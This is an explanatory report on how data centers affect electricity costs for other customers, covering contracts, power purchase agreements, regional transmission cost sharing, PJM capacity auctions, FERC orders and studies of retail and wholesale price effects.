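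A published tariff can still leave contract terms secret. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (2026), by Pomerantz of the watchdog group the Energy and Policy Institute, describes a tariff that Alabama Power proposed with no figures for contract length, minimum bills or prices. Each contract would take effect after 45 days unless regulators rejected it, and the company has redacted every key term in the contracts it has filed.

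Glaser Schoff and colleagues suggest a compromise in which utilities file signed contracts with the sensitive commercial details removed and regularly report how each data center's payments compare with the cost of serving it. They would also require letters of credit or cash instead of parent guarantees, which can be hard to collect on after a corporate restructuring. That would have avoided much of the argument over Meta and Beignet.

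### Power purchase agreements

Under a power purchase agreement, a data center's owner buys electricity from an independent generator at agreed prices, often for 15 to 25 years. The contract divides the risks between them. With a take-or-pay clause, the buyer pays for an agreed amount of power even if it uses less. The generator usually bears the risk of breakdowns, since the buyer often owes nothing for power the plant fails to produce.

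Suppose a data center agrees to buy the output of a 500 MW nuclear plant at $80 per MWh. If the plant runs 90 percent of the time, it earns about $315 million a year. Now suppose the data center needs only half of the power and the market price is $50 per MWh. Under a take-or-pay contract, it still owes the full $315 million. It can resell the other half for about $99 million, which is about $59 million less than it paid for that half.

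If the data center's owner goes bankrupt instead, the generator has to sell all its power at $50 and loses about $118 million a year. It can't add that loss to anyone's electricity bill, because it has no rate base and no captive customers. Its shareholders take the loss first, and its lenders take some if the company can't repay its debts. An industry-wide slump would increase the loss by lowering the market price.

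Power purchase agreements protect households less when the utility is the buyer. If a utility signs a long-term agreement and resells the power to a data center, its other customers may have to pay for power the data center no longer wants. Under the Louisiana settlement, any capacity that Entergy buys for Meta needs separate approval.

Technology companies have signed long-term agreements to help restart closed nuclear plants. In 2024 Microsoft signed a 20-year agreement with Constellation to support restarting the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor had closed in 2019. In 2025 Google signed a 25-year agreement with NextEra to restart the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. The owners expected to spend heavily before either plant sold any power, so they would bear most of the loss if a restart failed. Taxpayers share some of the risk at Three Mile Island because the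 federal government agreed to lend Constellation $1 billion.

Other agreements support plants that are already running. In 2025, Meta signed a 20-year deal for the Clinton nuclear plant in Illinois. It starts in 2027, when the plant's state subsidy expires.

The difference matters to other electricity buyers. Suppose a region has 105 GW of power plants and a peak demand of 100 GW, and a data center opens that uses 1 GW. If it signs an agreement with a plant that is already running, the region's spare capacity falls from 5 GW to 4 GW, and wholesale prices are likely to rise. If the agreement instead reopens a closed 1 GW reactor, spare capacity stays at 5 GW. A deal to keep a plant open has the same benefit only if the plant would otherwise have closed.

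The data center's extra demand raises prices with or without an agreement, because it would use up the same spare capacity if it bought its power on the market. But an agreement with an existing plant can let a company say it has paid for its own power even though it has added none. The agreement also leaves less power for factories and utilities that want long-term contracts to protect themselves from high prices.

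Martin and Peskoe warn that deals to put data centers next to power plants can raise market prices and distort the rates for delivering electricity. Amazon wanted to take more power directly from the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, beside its data center campus. The utilities AEP and Exelon objected that the arrangement could shift up to $140 million a year in grid costs to other customers. FERC rejected the expansion in November 2024. In 2025, Amazon and Talen, the plant's main owner, agreed to deliver the power over the grid instead.

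### Private plants

A data center with its own power plant may keep a grid connection for backup. Its owner pays for the plant, but the utility still has to keep lines and generation ready in case the plant fails. Suppose a 500 MW site needs full backup in only two months of the year. At the earlier example's rate of $20 a month per kilowatt of demand, the site owes $20 million if the utility bills it only for the power it draws. Reserving the same capacity all year would cost $120 million. If the utility built that capacity for the site, other customers pay most of the difference. Utilities can prevent this by charging for reserved backup capacity, but the price has to reflect how much equipment they keep available.

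An off-grid site gets no backup power from the utility, so the utility builds nothing for it that could be stranded. The largest proposed off-grid site is Amazon's 7.6 GW gas-powered data center in West Texas, which the data firm Cleanview reported in August 2026, according to Pomerantz. Microsoft is developing a site of about 2 GW with Chevron 30 miles away. If Amazon's plant closed early, Amazon and whoever finances the plant would bear the loss, although they might recover some of it by selling the turbines, which are currently scarce.

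Companies go off the grid mainly to avoid waiting five to seven years for a connection. Many of these projects are speculative, and a canceled one costs a utility's customers nothing. A finished one pays nothing toward the grid, so where the utility has spare capacity, other customers lose the contribution the data center would have made to shared costs. Where the utility would have had to build for the data center, those customers avoid the yearly shortfall and the risk of a stranded plant.

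Pomerantz wants data centers to stay on the grid and receive faster connections if they agree to pay for power and operate in ways that benefit other customers. He also objects to the pollution from off-grid gas projects, citing a BloombergNEF estimate that building all the projects it tracks would raise emissions from US power generation by 20 to 33 percent. Household electricity bills don't include the costs of this pollution, or any increase in gas prices from the extra demand.

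An off-grid site may also join the grid later, since many developers see their gas plants as a stopgap. If Amazon requested its site's full 7.6 GW from the grid, the utility would have to decide whether to build for a customer that can already supply itself.

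## Which costs does a contract with one customer miss?

A data center may raise its neighbors' bills even if it signs a strong contract, posts collateral and pays on time. The contract covers the power the data center uses and the equipment its own utility builds for it. But the site also relies on lines that many utilities share, and it competes with other buyers in the wholesale power market.

Severin Borenstein, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguishes four aims of ratepayer protection in his November 2026 post on the Energy Institute Blog. Grid investment for data centers shouldn't raise other customers' rates. Their demand shouldn't raise the wholesale price that others pay or make others' supply less reliable. Data centers should also meet their financial obligations even if they go bankrupt or move away. Guarantees and large-load tariffs mostly serve the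 last aim and the part of the first that concerns local grid investment.

### Lines that a whole region shares

Electricity spreads across every connected path between a power plant and a customer, so a large data center in one state can overload a line in a neighboring state, and utilities across the region share the cost of strengthening it.

Suppose a new line costs $100 million a year in a region with a peak demand of 100,000 MW, and planners approved it because of one 500 MW data center. The region uses PJM's method, which divides half the cost by demand and half by estimated benefit. The data center's utility serves a tenth of the region's demand and gets 60 percent of the estimated benefit, so it pays $5 million of the first half and $30 million of the second. If the state divides that $35 million among the utility's customers by demand, the data center pays $1.75 million, because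 it accounts for 5 percent of the utility's load. The utility's other customers pay about $33 million, and customers of other utilities pay $65 million.

A state commission that knew why the line was built could charge the data center the whole $35 million. It could not make the data center pay the other $65 million, because those charges go to utilities elsewhere, and the commissions that regulate those utilities have no authority over the data center. But when existing lines have spare capacity, a new data center that shares their cost reduces what nearby customers pay.

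FERC's June 2026 orders to the six grid operators address part of the problem. In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) proposed to treat as a "large load" any new commercial or industrial site with a peak of 50 MW or more. The definition applies to sites that connect to lines above 69 kilovolts, according to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*. Whoever takes transmission service for such a site would sign a cost recovery agreement, which promises the line's owner a minimum contribution, backed by collateral, even if the data center never opens. Collateral that the data center has already posted with its utility can count, so the developer doesn't have to post it twice.

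*FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (Wilson and Li, 2026) explains that the local utility, not the data center, will often sign the contract. If the data center never arrives, the cost may therefore stay with that utility. This is fairer to other utilities, but it leaves the utility's own customers dependent on its retail contract with the data center to protect them.

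The agreement also does little about the $65 million if the data center opens as planned. Consumer advocates from five states complained that FERC's order to PJM didn't address how to divide the cost of network upgrades (Howland 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). The Energy Department had proposed charging large loads 100 percent of that cost, but FERC's orders didn't adopt the rule. Borenstein's point about neighbors who also use a new line is a fair reason for not adopting it. But a rule could set a share between 100 percent and the 2 percent in the example, and most grid operators had no such rule. According to *Large Load Reform*, an August 2026 review by the think tank CSIS, only PJM and the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the Great Plains, might meet FERC's standards on cost shifting.

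### Why paying for your own power isn't enough

Now suppose the same region buys capacity at $100 per megawatt per day (MW-day), and a 1,000 MW data center opens. The region has to use more expensive plants, which raises the price to $110. Every buyer pays the market price, so the data center pays about $40 million a year. The other customers, who use no more power than before, pay $365 million a year more. The data center hasn't underpaid, and no contract with it would recover the $365 million, which goes to the owners of the region's power plants.

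Borenstein doubts that policy should normally do anything about these price effects. Fracking drove down the price of oil and gas, and nobody seriously argued that frackers should compensate existing producers. Gas export terminals can raise gas prices for Americans, and electric cars could raise electricity prices, but there are no similar proposals for exporters or drivers to compensate everyone else. In markets for beef, corn or memory chips, a change in demand moves money between buyers and sellers. Economists usually treat that as an ordinary market outcome, because higher prices also encourage sellers to produce more.

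He concedes that data centers may be different because of the speed and size of their demand, and he lists fears of AI and local opposition as other possible reasons. The last two explain why politicians might want an exception, but the economic case for one rests on speed and size, since a higher price works only if sellers can respond in time. PJM's recent auctions are a good test of whether they can.

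### How PJM buys capacity

PJM pays power plants to be available in each "delivery year," which runs from June to May, separately from what they earn by selling energy. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) describes the latest auction, held in July 2026.

PJM starts with a forecast of peak demand, which was about 166,000 MW for 2028–29. It doesn't run its own queue for large customers, so it relies on utilities to report the data centers they expect. It then adds a 20 percent reserve, enough to limit shortages to about one in ten years. PJM counts a plant that sometimes breaks down at less than its full size, and after that adjustment it needed 156,013 MW.

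Next, PJM draws a demand curve that sets how much it will pay at each level of supply. The price is high when capacity is short and low when there is plenty. Owners of existing plants generally have to offer them, and PJM limits their offers if they have enough market power to inflate the price. Owners of planned plants and customers willing to cut their use on request can also make offers. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first until the next one would cost more than the curve allows. Every accepted seller gets the same price.

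A cap and a floor agreed with the region's governors and FERC have overridden the curve in the last three auctions. In July the cap was $325 per MW-day, and PJM rejected every offer above it. PJM bought 138,318 MW. Some utilities arrange their own capacity outside the auction, and they added 10,864 MW. The total of 149,182 MW was 6,831 MW short of the requirement.

PJM then charges the companies that supply retail customers, according to those customers' share of peak demand. The companies pass the charge on in their bills.

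| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Auction total | Reserve bought | Reserve target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 20.4% | 17.7% |
| 2025–26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| 2026–27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% | 18.6% |
| 2027–28 | $333.44 (cap) | $16.4 billion | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 2028–29 | $325.00 (cap) | $16.4 billion | 14.7% | 20.0% |

These totals overstate what customers pay, because some suppliers own plants or have private contracts at other prices. Data centers also weren't the only cause of the jump in 2025–26, since PJM changed how it credits plants that year. But they account for most of the growth in demand since then. PJM (2025) raised its peak forecast by about 5,250 MW for the 2027–28 auction, nearly 5,100 MW of it from data centers. The auction fell 6,516 MW short. Without that one year's data center growth, the shortfall would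 have been about 1,800 MW, but the price would probably still have reached the cap.

When PJM (2026) announced the July results, it said the shortfall would leave it with slimmer reserves and greater risk, though that doesn't mean there will be blackouts. Households share that risk with data centers unless the data centers have agreed to cut their use first. This is the reliability problem on Borenstein's list. PJM has scheduled the next auction, for 2029–30, for December 2026.

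### Is this demand an exception?

High prices have so far brought PJM very little new supply. The July auction attracted 525 MW of new plants and upgrades to existing ones, while the requirement rose by 3,613 MW. PJM bought 3,733 MW more than in the previous auction, mostly because it gave existing plants more credit for reliability and because fewer owners held capacity back.

Julia Hoos of Aurora Energy Research told Utility Dive after the 2027–28 auction that projects in PJM were "still struggling to get built," and blamed permits, financing and a shortage of gas turbines. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* reached a similar conclusion. Faster grid studies help, but they don't shorten permitting or construction. Capacity markets depend on demand growing gradually and predictably, as ThinkSet points out, but a data center can open years before a power plant ordered on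 the same day.

This makes a good case for a temporary exception. In an ordinary market, buyers pay more for a while and get more supply in return, but PJM's customers are paying more than eleven times the 2024–25 price for a smaller reserve. The case for a permanent rule is weaker, because nobody asked customers to compensate the owners of power plants when capacity was plentiful and cost $28.92. The cap protects customers from still higher prices, but PJM acknowledges that a cap below its demand curve can discourage investment in new plants.

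Data centers already pay for their own wholesale power, and the payment adds no supply. Requiring them to pay for it, which Borenstein says people often propose, therefore wouldn't help.

### Paying for data centers that never arrive

PJM buys capacity for the demand it forecasts, before it knows which data centers will open. Suppose the forecast includes a 1,000 MW site. At July's price, the capacity to cover it costs about $110 million a year. If the site never opens, PJM still pays the power plants because they provided the capacity they promised. The unopened site has no share of peak demand, so everyone who does use power pays its share of the charge. A minimum bill like AEP Ohio's doesn't cover this cost because it pays only for lines.

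PJM can partly correct for an inflated forecast by selling back capacity it no longer needs in smaller auctions held closer to the delivery year. One for 2027–28 is due in February 2027. But if many data centers fail to appear at once, PJM will probably have to sell for less than it paid. In a shortage, however, PJM can't buy capacity from plants that don't exist, so an inflated forecast mainly helps keep the price at the cap.

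Longer contracts put more money at risk. PJM wants to fill the gap left by the July auction with a one-time "reliability backstop." PJM would buy capacity for up to 15 years at an average price of at most $555 per MW-day. It had planned to take offers from September 30 to October 21 (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). On September 29, FERC suspended the plan for five months, largely over who would pay.

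Utilities then lowered their forecasts for data centers and other large loads. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that by early November, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought the target could fall from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW. At the price ceiling, 6,800 MW would cost about $1.4 billion a year and 630 MW about $130 million. A cut of only about 4 percent in PJM's peak forecast would lower the target that much. PJM hasn't recalculated the target yet, but the delay may have spared customers some very expensive 15-year contracts for data centers that utilities no longer expect by 2028.

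On October 29 PJM (2026) filed a new version, with bidding to open on March 1, 2027. It would divide the cost according to how much each area's large loads grow between the actual peak of summer 2026 and the 2028–29 forecast. Utilities would have to report "firm" growth before bidding opens. This gives them a reason to leave out doubtful projects, and perhaps some real ones, because reporting more growth would increase their share of the cost.

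After the purchase, retail suppliers would owe their share for the whole term, even if the data center they had counted on never opened. PJM would take collateral from them and keep charging them if they left the region. PJM cannot bill the data center itself, so it said in August that the plan's success depends on states protecting their retail customers from cost shifts (Howland (2026), in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). In October, the Energy Department asked PJM to track which projects open and which ones their developers delay, shrink or cancel, so that the cost of new plants can be charged to the customers responsible (Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). This tracking would help a state only if it already had a contract or a rule that let it charge those customers.

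### Bringing new supply

A data center can avoid raising the price if it brings enough new supply to match its demand, which the industry calls "bring your own new capacity." In the earlier example, 1,000 MW of new capacity plus a reserve would keep the price at $100. The supply has to be new, because power purchase agreements with plants that are already running don't add any.

PJM's board chose a version of it in 2026, under which large loads would have to bring capacity or accept cuts when PJM asked, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint*. PJM's independent market monitor wanted a stricter rule that would make large loads wait in a queue until there was enough capacity and transmission to serve them. FERC denied the monitor's complaint. On October 9 it also rejected most of PJM's plan, because the provision for curtailing loads without matching generation intruded on state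 jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

The states may not find it any easier. A majority of them bar the AI industry from supplying its own power, according to an article in the policy journal American Affairs. The article proposes that utilities price grid access by having data centers bid against one another for connections, so that data centers pay at least the added cost of serving them. That could raise money for power lines, but it wouldn't get power plants built any sooner.

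Voluntary arrangements are further along. In June PJM began matching large customers with developers of new plants, batteries and demand reduction, for contracts that often last ten years or more. SPP offers a study within 90 days to large loads that pair up with designated generation. FERC's June orders told other operators to consider something similar for plants within two substations of the customer. Such a plant could start sending power to the grid before completing the usual studies, as long as it sent no more than the customer was expected to use in that hour. This would save time, but the developer would still have to find a turbine.

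Borenstein notes that extra data center demand has little effect on the wholesale price in the great majority of hours. The expensive hours are the few when supply is nearly exhausted. A plant that runs all year is a costly way to cover those hours if the data center could use less power during them.

### Interruptible service and sites next to power plants

A data center that agrees to stop drawing from the grid when supply is tight needs little or no reserved capacity. FERC worked out much of the detail for sites beside a power plant, where the rules had particularly favored the customer.

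PJM's rules allowed some customers to subtract their own generation from their demand, a practice known as netting. A 500 MW data center with a 500 MW plant on the same site could therefore appear to need nothing from the grid, even though it relied on the grid for backup. In its December 2025 *Order On Show Cause Proceeding*, FERC found that PJM didn't fully count these loads when planning how much capacity it needed, and that the rules shifted costs onto others.

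The order requires whoever takes transmission service for such a site to choose how much it wants to rely on the grid. Mondaq's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* lists the options:

- Full network service, which bills the site for its entire demand, including what its own plant supplies.
- An interim version that the grid can interrupt until the necessary upgrades are finished.
- Firm service up to a fixed reservation, with PJM buying capacity only for that amount.
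- Non-firm service up to a fixed amount, which the grid can interrupt.

If the 500 MW site reserved 100 MW of firm service, PJM would need about 94 MW of capacity for it instead of 470 MW. At July's price, that would save around $45 million a year. In return, the data center could never draw more than 100 MW from the grid. If its plant failed, it would have to shut down most of its computers or run on batteries and backup generators.

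Interruptible service protects other customers from high prices and thin reserves better than any contract covering the data center's own bill. But it also reduces what the data center pays toward shared lines, so it won't fully satisfy anyone who agrees with NRDC that data centers should pay as much toward the common grid as other large customers.

The order also bars a plant that already serves the grid from switching to supply a data center until the upgrades needed to keep the grid reliable are in service, at the plant's expense, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. Those upgrades replace the plant's support for the wires but not its output, so other customers could still face higher prices.

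In June 2026, FERC responded to requests to reconsider the order by keeping its finding against netting and setting the rates and terms for the new services (FERC, 2026). It also told PJM to base the netting limit on the size of the customer's load rather than its generator (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing*, 2026).

FERC's other June orders extended much of this to the other grid operators. They call for interruptible services and a limit on netting, and for large customers to supply hourly forecasts and pay for live metering and equipment that lets grid operators disconnect them remotely. The metering and equipment make a customer's promise to cut power use more valuable, because the grid operator can check and enforce it.

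### What the grid operators filed

The operators originally had until mid-August to defend their rules or propose new ones, and FERC let them ask for 90 more days. SPP already had a process for large loads. Data center capacity had grown by 43 percent a year since 2020 in the region of the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs from Manitoba to Louisiana, but Wilson and Li noted in June that MISO had not set a date for changing its rules.

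Most of the grid operators' filings to FERC arrived around November 16. Patel (2026), in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, counted five operators by November 19. Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter article *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*, counted all six. PJM proposed to study new plants and large customers together, while others focused on flexible demand, bring-your-own-capacity rules and making costs visible (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

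PJM's Fast Energization plan (PJM 2026) would cut the time for studies from two years to one, require developers to show that they are ready and put up money earlier than they do now, and offer the new interruptible services. In *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (Miller 2026), John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association argues that the plan would instead slow both new generation and customer connections. His group speaks for large buyers of power, who have an obvious interest in quick connections, but his argument has some support, because FERC thought that studying a large load should take 60 to 90 days and PJM proposes a year. PJM responds that one joint study replaces several overlapping ones and covers the power plants that the new customers will need.

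PJM's plan doesn't protect anyone yet. PJM asked FERC for a 60-day comment period and a decision within 120 days, or by about mid-March 2027. If FERC approves the plan, states will be able to see the cost of the upgrades that data centers cause and bill the data centers for it. Virginia's commission could use those figures to charge a Virginia data center for Virginia's share of a new line. Maryland's commission could see the same figures but would still have to collect Maryland's share from Maryland customers.

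## Are other customers already paying?

Other customers are already paying in PJM's region, where data centers helped push up the price of capacity. Households there have been paying the higher price since June 2025. In much of the rest of the country, data centers have so far probably lowered other customers' bills slightly or made little difference. The evidence is uneven, partly because researchers have measured different prices in different years.

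### State prices and growing demand

Berkeley Lab and Brattle publish the most complete figures on what customers pay. In July they updated Berkeley Lab's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026) with data through 2025. According to Utility Dive, the average price rose 2.6 percent after inflation that year, leaving it 3 percent above its 2019 level. Without adjusting for inflation, prices have risen 33 percent since 2019 for households, 26 percent for commercial customers and 27 percent for industry.

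After inflation, electricity prices generally fell in states where sales grew quickly and rose in states where sales shrank. Wiser, Barbose and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Factors Impacting Retail Electricity Prices in the United States*. Most of the increase in utilities' costs came from lines and local networks, including old equipment, storm repairs and wildfire prevention, while new power supply was fairly cheap. Growing states could therefore spread grid costs over more sales without spending much on the extra power. PJM's region was the exception, because it had too few power plants to meet the growth.

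This pattern doesn't prove that growth lowers prices, since companies that use a lot of power look for places where it is cheap. The problem is worse in simpler comparisons. *Have data centers increased the price of electricity* (2026), from the Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group, compares each state's number of data centers with its electricity price and finds almost no correlation (-0.053). That measure counts a small server building the same as a gigawatt campus. Even a perfect measure wouldn't separate the effect of data centers on prices from the effect of prices on where companies build.

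### Before and after a data center opens

Watten and Bistline tried to separate the two. They work at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit funded largely by utilities. Their method, called instrumental variables, uses only the part of data center growth that can be predicted from factors otherwise unrelated to local power prices. They estimate that a 10 percent increase in data center capacity lowered household prices by about 0.4 percent between 2015 and 2024. If the same proportion held for bigger changes, doubling capacity would lower prices by about 3 percent, or roughly $45 a year for a household that uses 12,000 kilowatt-hours at 13.5 cents. They warn that a supply shortage could reverse the effect.

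Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech and his co-author Yiyang Zeng found the opposite in some counties. Using data from 2010 to 2024, they compared price changes in counties where a data center opened with those in counties without one, from three years before the opening to three years after. In counties that share a utility with few others, electricity prices rose about 5 percent. Industrial customers paid 6.6 percent more, and households and businesses paid 3.6 percent more. Elsewhere the effect was weaker or statistically insignificant. Yue and Zeng think the effect is harder to measure there because a utility that serves many counties spreads its costs over all of them.

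The two results may both be right. A utility that mostly serves one county is usually small, and a small utility is less likely to have spare equipment when a large customer arrives. But the typical data center opening in the Georgia Tech data was only 10 MW, a fiftieth the size of the site in the earlier examples, so we can't infer much about a gigawatt campus from either estimate. Yue and Zeng also can't rule out that data centers chose counties that were already growing faster.

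A third study, *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026), also found that electricity prices rose, but only some time after data centers grew. It predicted each county's data center growth from things that power prices couldn't have influenced, such as how close the county already was to long-distance fiber lines. The delay makes sense, since a utility's new costs reach most bills at its next rate case. Studies ending in 2024 therefore probably miss much of the cost of the AI building boom.

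### Did data centers cover their costs?

In *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates*, Beer, Chan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies for E3 and found no evidence that other customers had subsidized data centers. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for the review and read it before publication.

Two of the more detailed studies in the review are E3's own. One, which Amazon paid for, compared what Amazon's data centers pay four utilities in California, Oregon, Virginia and Mississippi with the extra cost of serving them. Amazon covered the extra cost in every case, and the average surplus was $3.4 million a year. At the example utility, with 20 million MWh of sales to other customers, that surplus would lower their price by less than 0.02 cents per kilowatt-hour.

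The other study, which E3 did in 2024 for the Virginia legislature's audit commission, found that Virginia's rates had divided costs fairly between data centers and everyone else. E3 also warned that other customers could pay too much if data centers grew faster than regulators updated rates. It thought growth was unlikely to lower rates soon unless utilities built a great deal of new generation and transmission.

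Beer and colleagues define a cost shift narrowly. If new demand makes power more expensive for everyone, and each customer class pays its proper share of the higher total, they call that a rate increase, not a cost shift. So their main finding could be right even if households are paying more because of data centers. They also say that few quantitative studies exist and that many of those show only correlation.

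The most direct evidence of a cost shift concerns transmission. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reviewed PJM's planning documents for 2024 and found that utilities had planned 130 local transmission projects in seven states to connect data centers. The projects cost $4.36 billion in total, and utilities described only six as having no cost to other customers.

*The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026), Columbia University's review of existing research, says customers "were charged" this $4.36 billion in 2024. That overstates the yearly burden, because utilities recover the cost of a line over decades. At the 10 percent first-year cost used in the earlier examples, the charge would be about $440 million in the first year across the seven states. Data centers pay part of that through their own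 transmission charges, and some may have paid for equipment under contracts that the planning documents don't show. The $4.36 billion is therefore a poor measure of how much other customers have lost, though it does show how hard these costs are to trace.

### Higher wholesale prices

The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas has the best estimates of how data centers affect wholesale energy prices. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026) models more than 3,000 coal, gas and oil units. For each hour, the model runs the cheapest available units first until they meet demand, and the cost of the last unit sets the price. The estimated effect of data centers is the difference between this price and the price the model gives when it runs without their demand.

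Owners don't publish how much power their data centers use, so Kay and colleagues tried several guesses. The March 2026 version of their paper put the effect at 2 to 6 percent nationally. In the region that includes northern Virginia, data centers added about $5 per MWh, or more than 10 percent. In Texas they added less than $1, although it had the second-most data center capacity. Kay and colleagues think this is because Texas has built new supply faster than any other state.

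The March model kept the flow of power between regions fixed, so local plants had to supply every extra megawatt-hour. In October, Kay and colleagues released a revision in which 23 regions trade with one another up to the limits of the lines between them. The estimated effect by 2025 rose to 6.9 percent nationally and 15 percent in northern Virginia. Their preferred forecast for 2028 is 12.3 percent, below the 20 percent they gave for moderate growth in March. In the revised model, prices also rise in regions with few data centers, because power that those regions would have used goes to their neighbors.

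About half of the extra money goes to generators that would have run anyway and now get a higher price. In states with traditional utilities, much of this gain should return to customers, because the utility owns the plants and regulators base its rates on cost. In regions with competitive markets, the generators keep it. The March version estimated that transfer at about $5.6 billion from 2021 through September 2025.

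In another Dallas Fed analysis, *Data Center Boom Expected to Raise Electricity Component of PCE Inflation*, Kay, Kilian and Taylor (2026) assume that wholesale power makes up about half of what customers pay. At that share, a 6.9 percent rise in wholesale prices would add about 3.5 percent to bills if customers paid all of it. Kay, Kilian and Taylor expect data centers to add between 0.04 and 0.13 percentage points to national inflation in 2030. Beer and colleagues object that this forecast assumes that higher wholesale costs reach customers at once and that regulators do nothing to shield them. That is a fair criticism of the forecast, but it doesn't affect the estimates for past years.

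Prices also rise near data centers when local lines are full. Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt of the University of Southern California found that the congestion part of the local wholesale price rose by $2.30 per MWh in the year after an area's first data center opened, according to the National Center for Energy Analytics' *Don't Blame the Data Centers*. That would add about $28 to the annual bill of a household using 12 MWh a year, if its supplier passed on the whole increase. The Columbia review cites a larger figure, with prices up to 20 percent higher near data centers than in places more than 150 miles away. But that figure only compares locations, so it has the same weakness as the comparisons of states.

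*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026), which researchers at the National Laboratory of the Rockies helped write, concludes that data centers raise household costs more through wholesale prices than through new grid equipment.

### PJM's capacity bill

The Dallas Fed's estimates leave out capacity, where data centers have had their largest measured effect on customers. Monitoring Analytics (2026), PJM's independent market monitor, recalculated PJM's capacity auctions without data centers. It found that including them raised the cost of the 2027–28 auction by $6.5 billion, or 65.5 percent.

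The monitor's estimate for the July 2026 auction is about $6.3 billion, according to Southern Maryland News Net's *Data Center Power Demand Expected to Add Billions in Costs* (2026). BTW Media reported that the total for the last four auctions is $29.4 billion, or 46 percent of their total cost.

Customers haven't paid all of that yet, because each auction covers a future year and the last two cover June 2027 to May 2029. The other $16.6 billion is for June 2025 to May 2027, and PJM had charged roughly three-quarters of it by December 2026. The $16.6 billion also includes the data centers' own payments.

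The monitor estimated that data centers added $10.48 per MWh to PJM's wholesale price in 2026 through July, according to Utility Dive. At that rate, a household using 12,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay about $125 more, if the household's supplier buys all its capacity at the auction price. This is nearly three times the saving that Watten and Bistline's estimate implies for a doubling of data center capacity.

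The price cap hides part of the effect. Without it, the 2027–28 auction would have cost another $9.9 billion, according to the monitor's figures in Utility Dive. Once the price reaches the cap, more data center demand shrinks the reserve instead of raising the price.

Beer and colleagues estimate a smaller effect from data centers. The price rose from $29 to $270 per MW-day between the auctions for 2024–25 and 2025–26, and they attribute $121 of that increase, about half, to growth in demand. Data centers accounted for about 93 percent of that growth. Retirements of old plants and changes in PJM's rules also raised the price.

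The two estimates measure different things. Suppose the price would stay at $30 if only demand grew or only a few plants closed, but would reach $270 if both happened. Either removing the growth in demand or reopening the plants would then eliminate the whole $240 increase. The monitor's method would attribute all of the increase to data centers, while E3's would attribute half to each cause. The monitor's method is better for estimating what PJM's customers would have paid without data centers, although it assumes that power plant owners would have offered the same supply at much lower prices. E3's method is better for deciding how much blame data centers deserve.

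### Why the results differ

As in the earlier examples, new demand lowers the average price only if serving it costs less per kilowatt-hour than the existing average. In a competitive market, new demand can also raise the price of the power customers were already buying, so growth in a region can quickly go from cheap to expensive.

State averages can't show this kind of effect when it crosses a state border. Dominion owns power plants, so its Virginia customers felt little of the rise in PJM's capacity price. Customers in Maryland and Pennsylvania had some of the largest increases in the region, according to Beer and colleagues. In a comparison of states, demand grew quickly and prices rose little in Virginia, while the reverse happened in Maryland. Growth then appears to keep prices down, even if Virginia's data centers helped raise Maryland's prices.

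Most of the favorable evidence also comes from before 2025, when many regions still had spare power plants. Rivera Rivota and colleagues report that inflation-adjusted electricity prices rose in 2025 even in Virginia and Texas, where they had been falling.

| Study | What it measured | Result | Who did or funded the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab | State retail prices, 2019–2025 | Lower where demand grew, except in PJM | US Department of Energy |
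| Watten and Bistline | Retail prices, 2015–2024 | Household prices down 0.4% for each 10% more data center capacity | EPRI |
| Georgia Tech | County retail prices, 2010–2024 | Up 5% in counties that share a utility with few others | University researchers |
| Beer and colleagues | Subsidies, in 11 earlier studies | None found | Data Center Coalition |
| Kay and colleagues | Wholesale energy prices to 2025 | Up 6.9% nationally | Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas |
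| Monitoring Analytics | PJM capacity auctions for 2025–2029 | $29.4 billion more | PJM's market monitor |

Funding doesn't fully explain why the studies disagree. Berkeley Lab used public money and found that demand growth usually went with lower prices. E3 found no past subsidy in its work for either Virginia's legislature or Amazon. The Columbia review had support from Google.org, Google's charity, but covers the case against data centers at length. Sponsors do influence which questions get studied, though. Industry groups have mostly paid for research on whether data centers cover their assigned costs, or on national averages. Charles River Associates' *Retail rate trends in the US* (2026), written for the utilities' trade association, calls the idea that rates are rising rapidly nationwide "inaccurate or incomplete." Berkeley Lab's figures support that, but a national finding doesn't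 rule out rapid increases in a particular state, such as Maryland.

### Almost no evidence on stranding

These estimates measure what happened to prices as data centers arrived, or what happened when PJM bought capacity for data centers it expected. None measures what happens to other customers' bills when a utility builds for a data center that doesn't open or soon closes.

These estimates can't be reversed to predict how much household prices would rise if data centers left. Reversing Watten and Bistline's figure implies that losing a tenth of a state's data center capacity would raise household prices by only 0.4 percent. But their data come from years when utilities could often serve new data centers with equipment they already had. A utility that had just spent $2 billion to serve one customer would still have most of that money to recover after the customer stopped paying.

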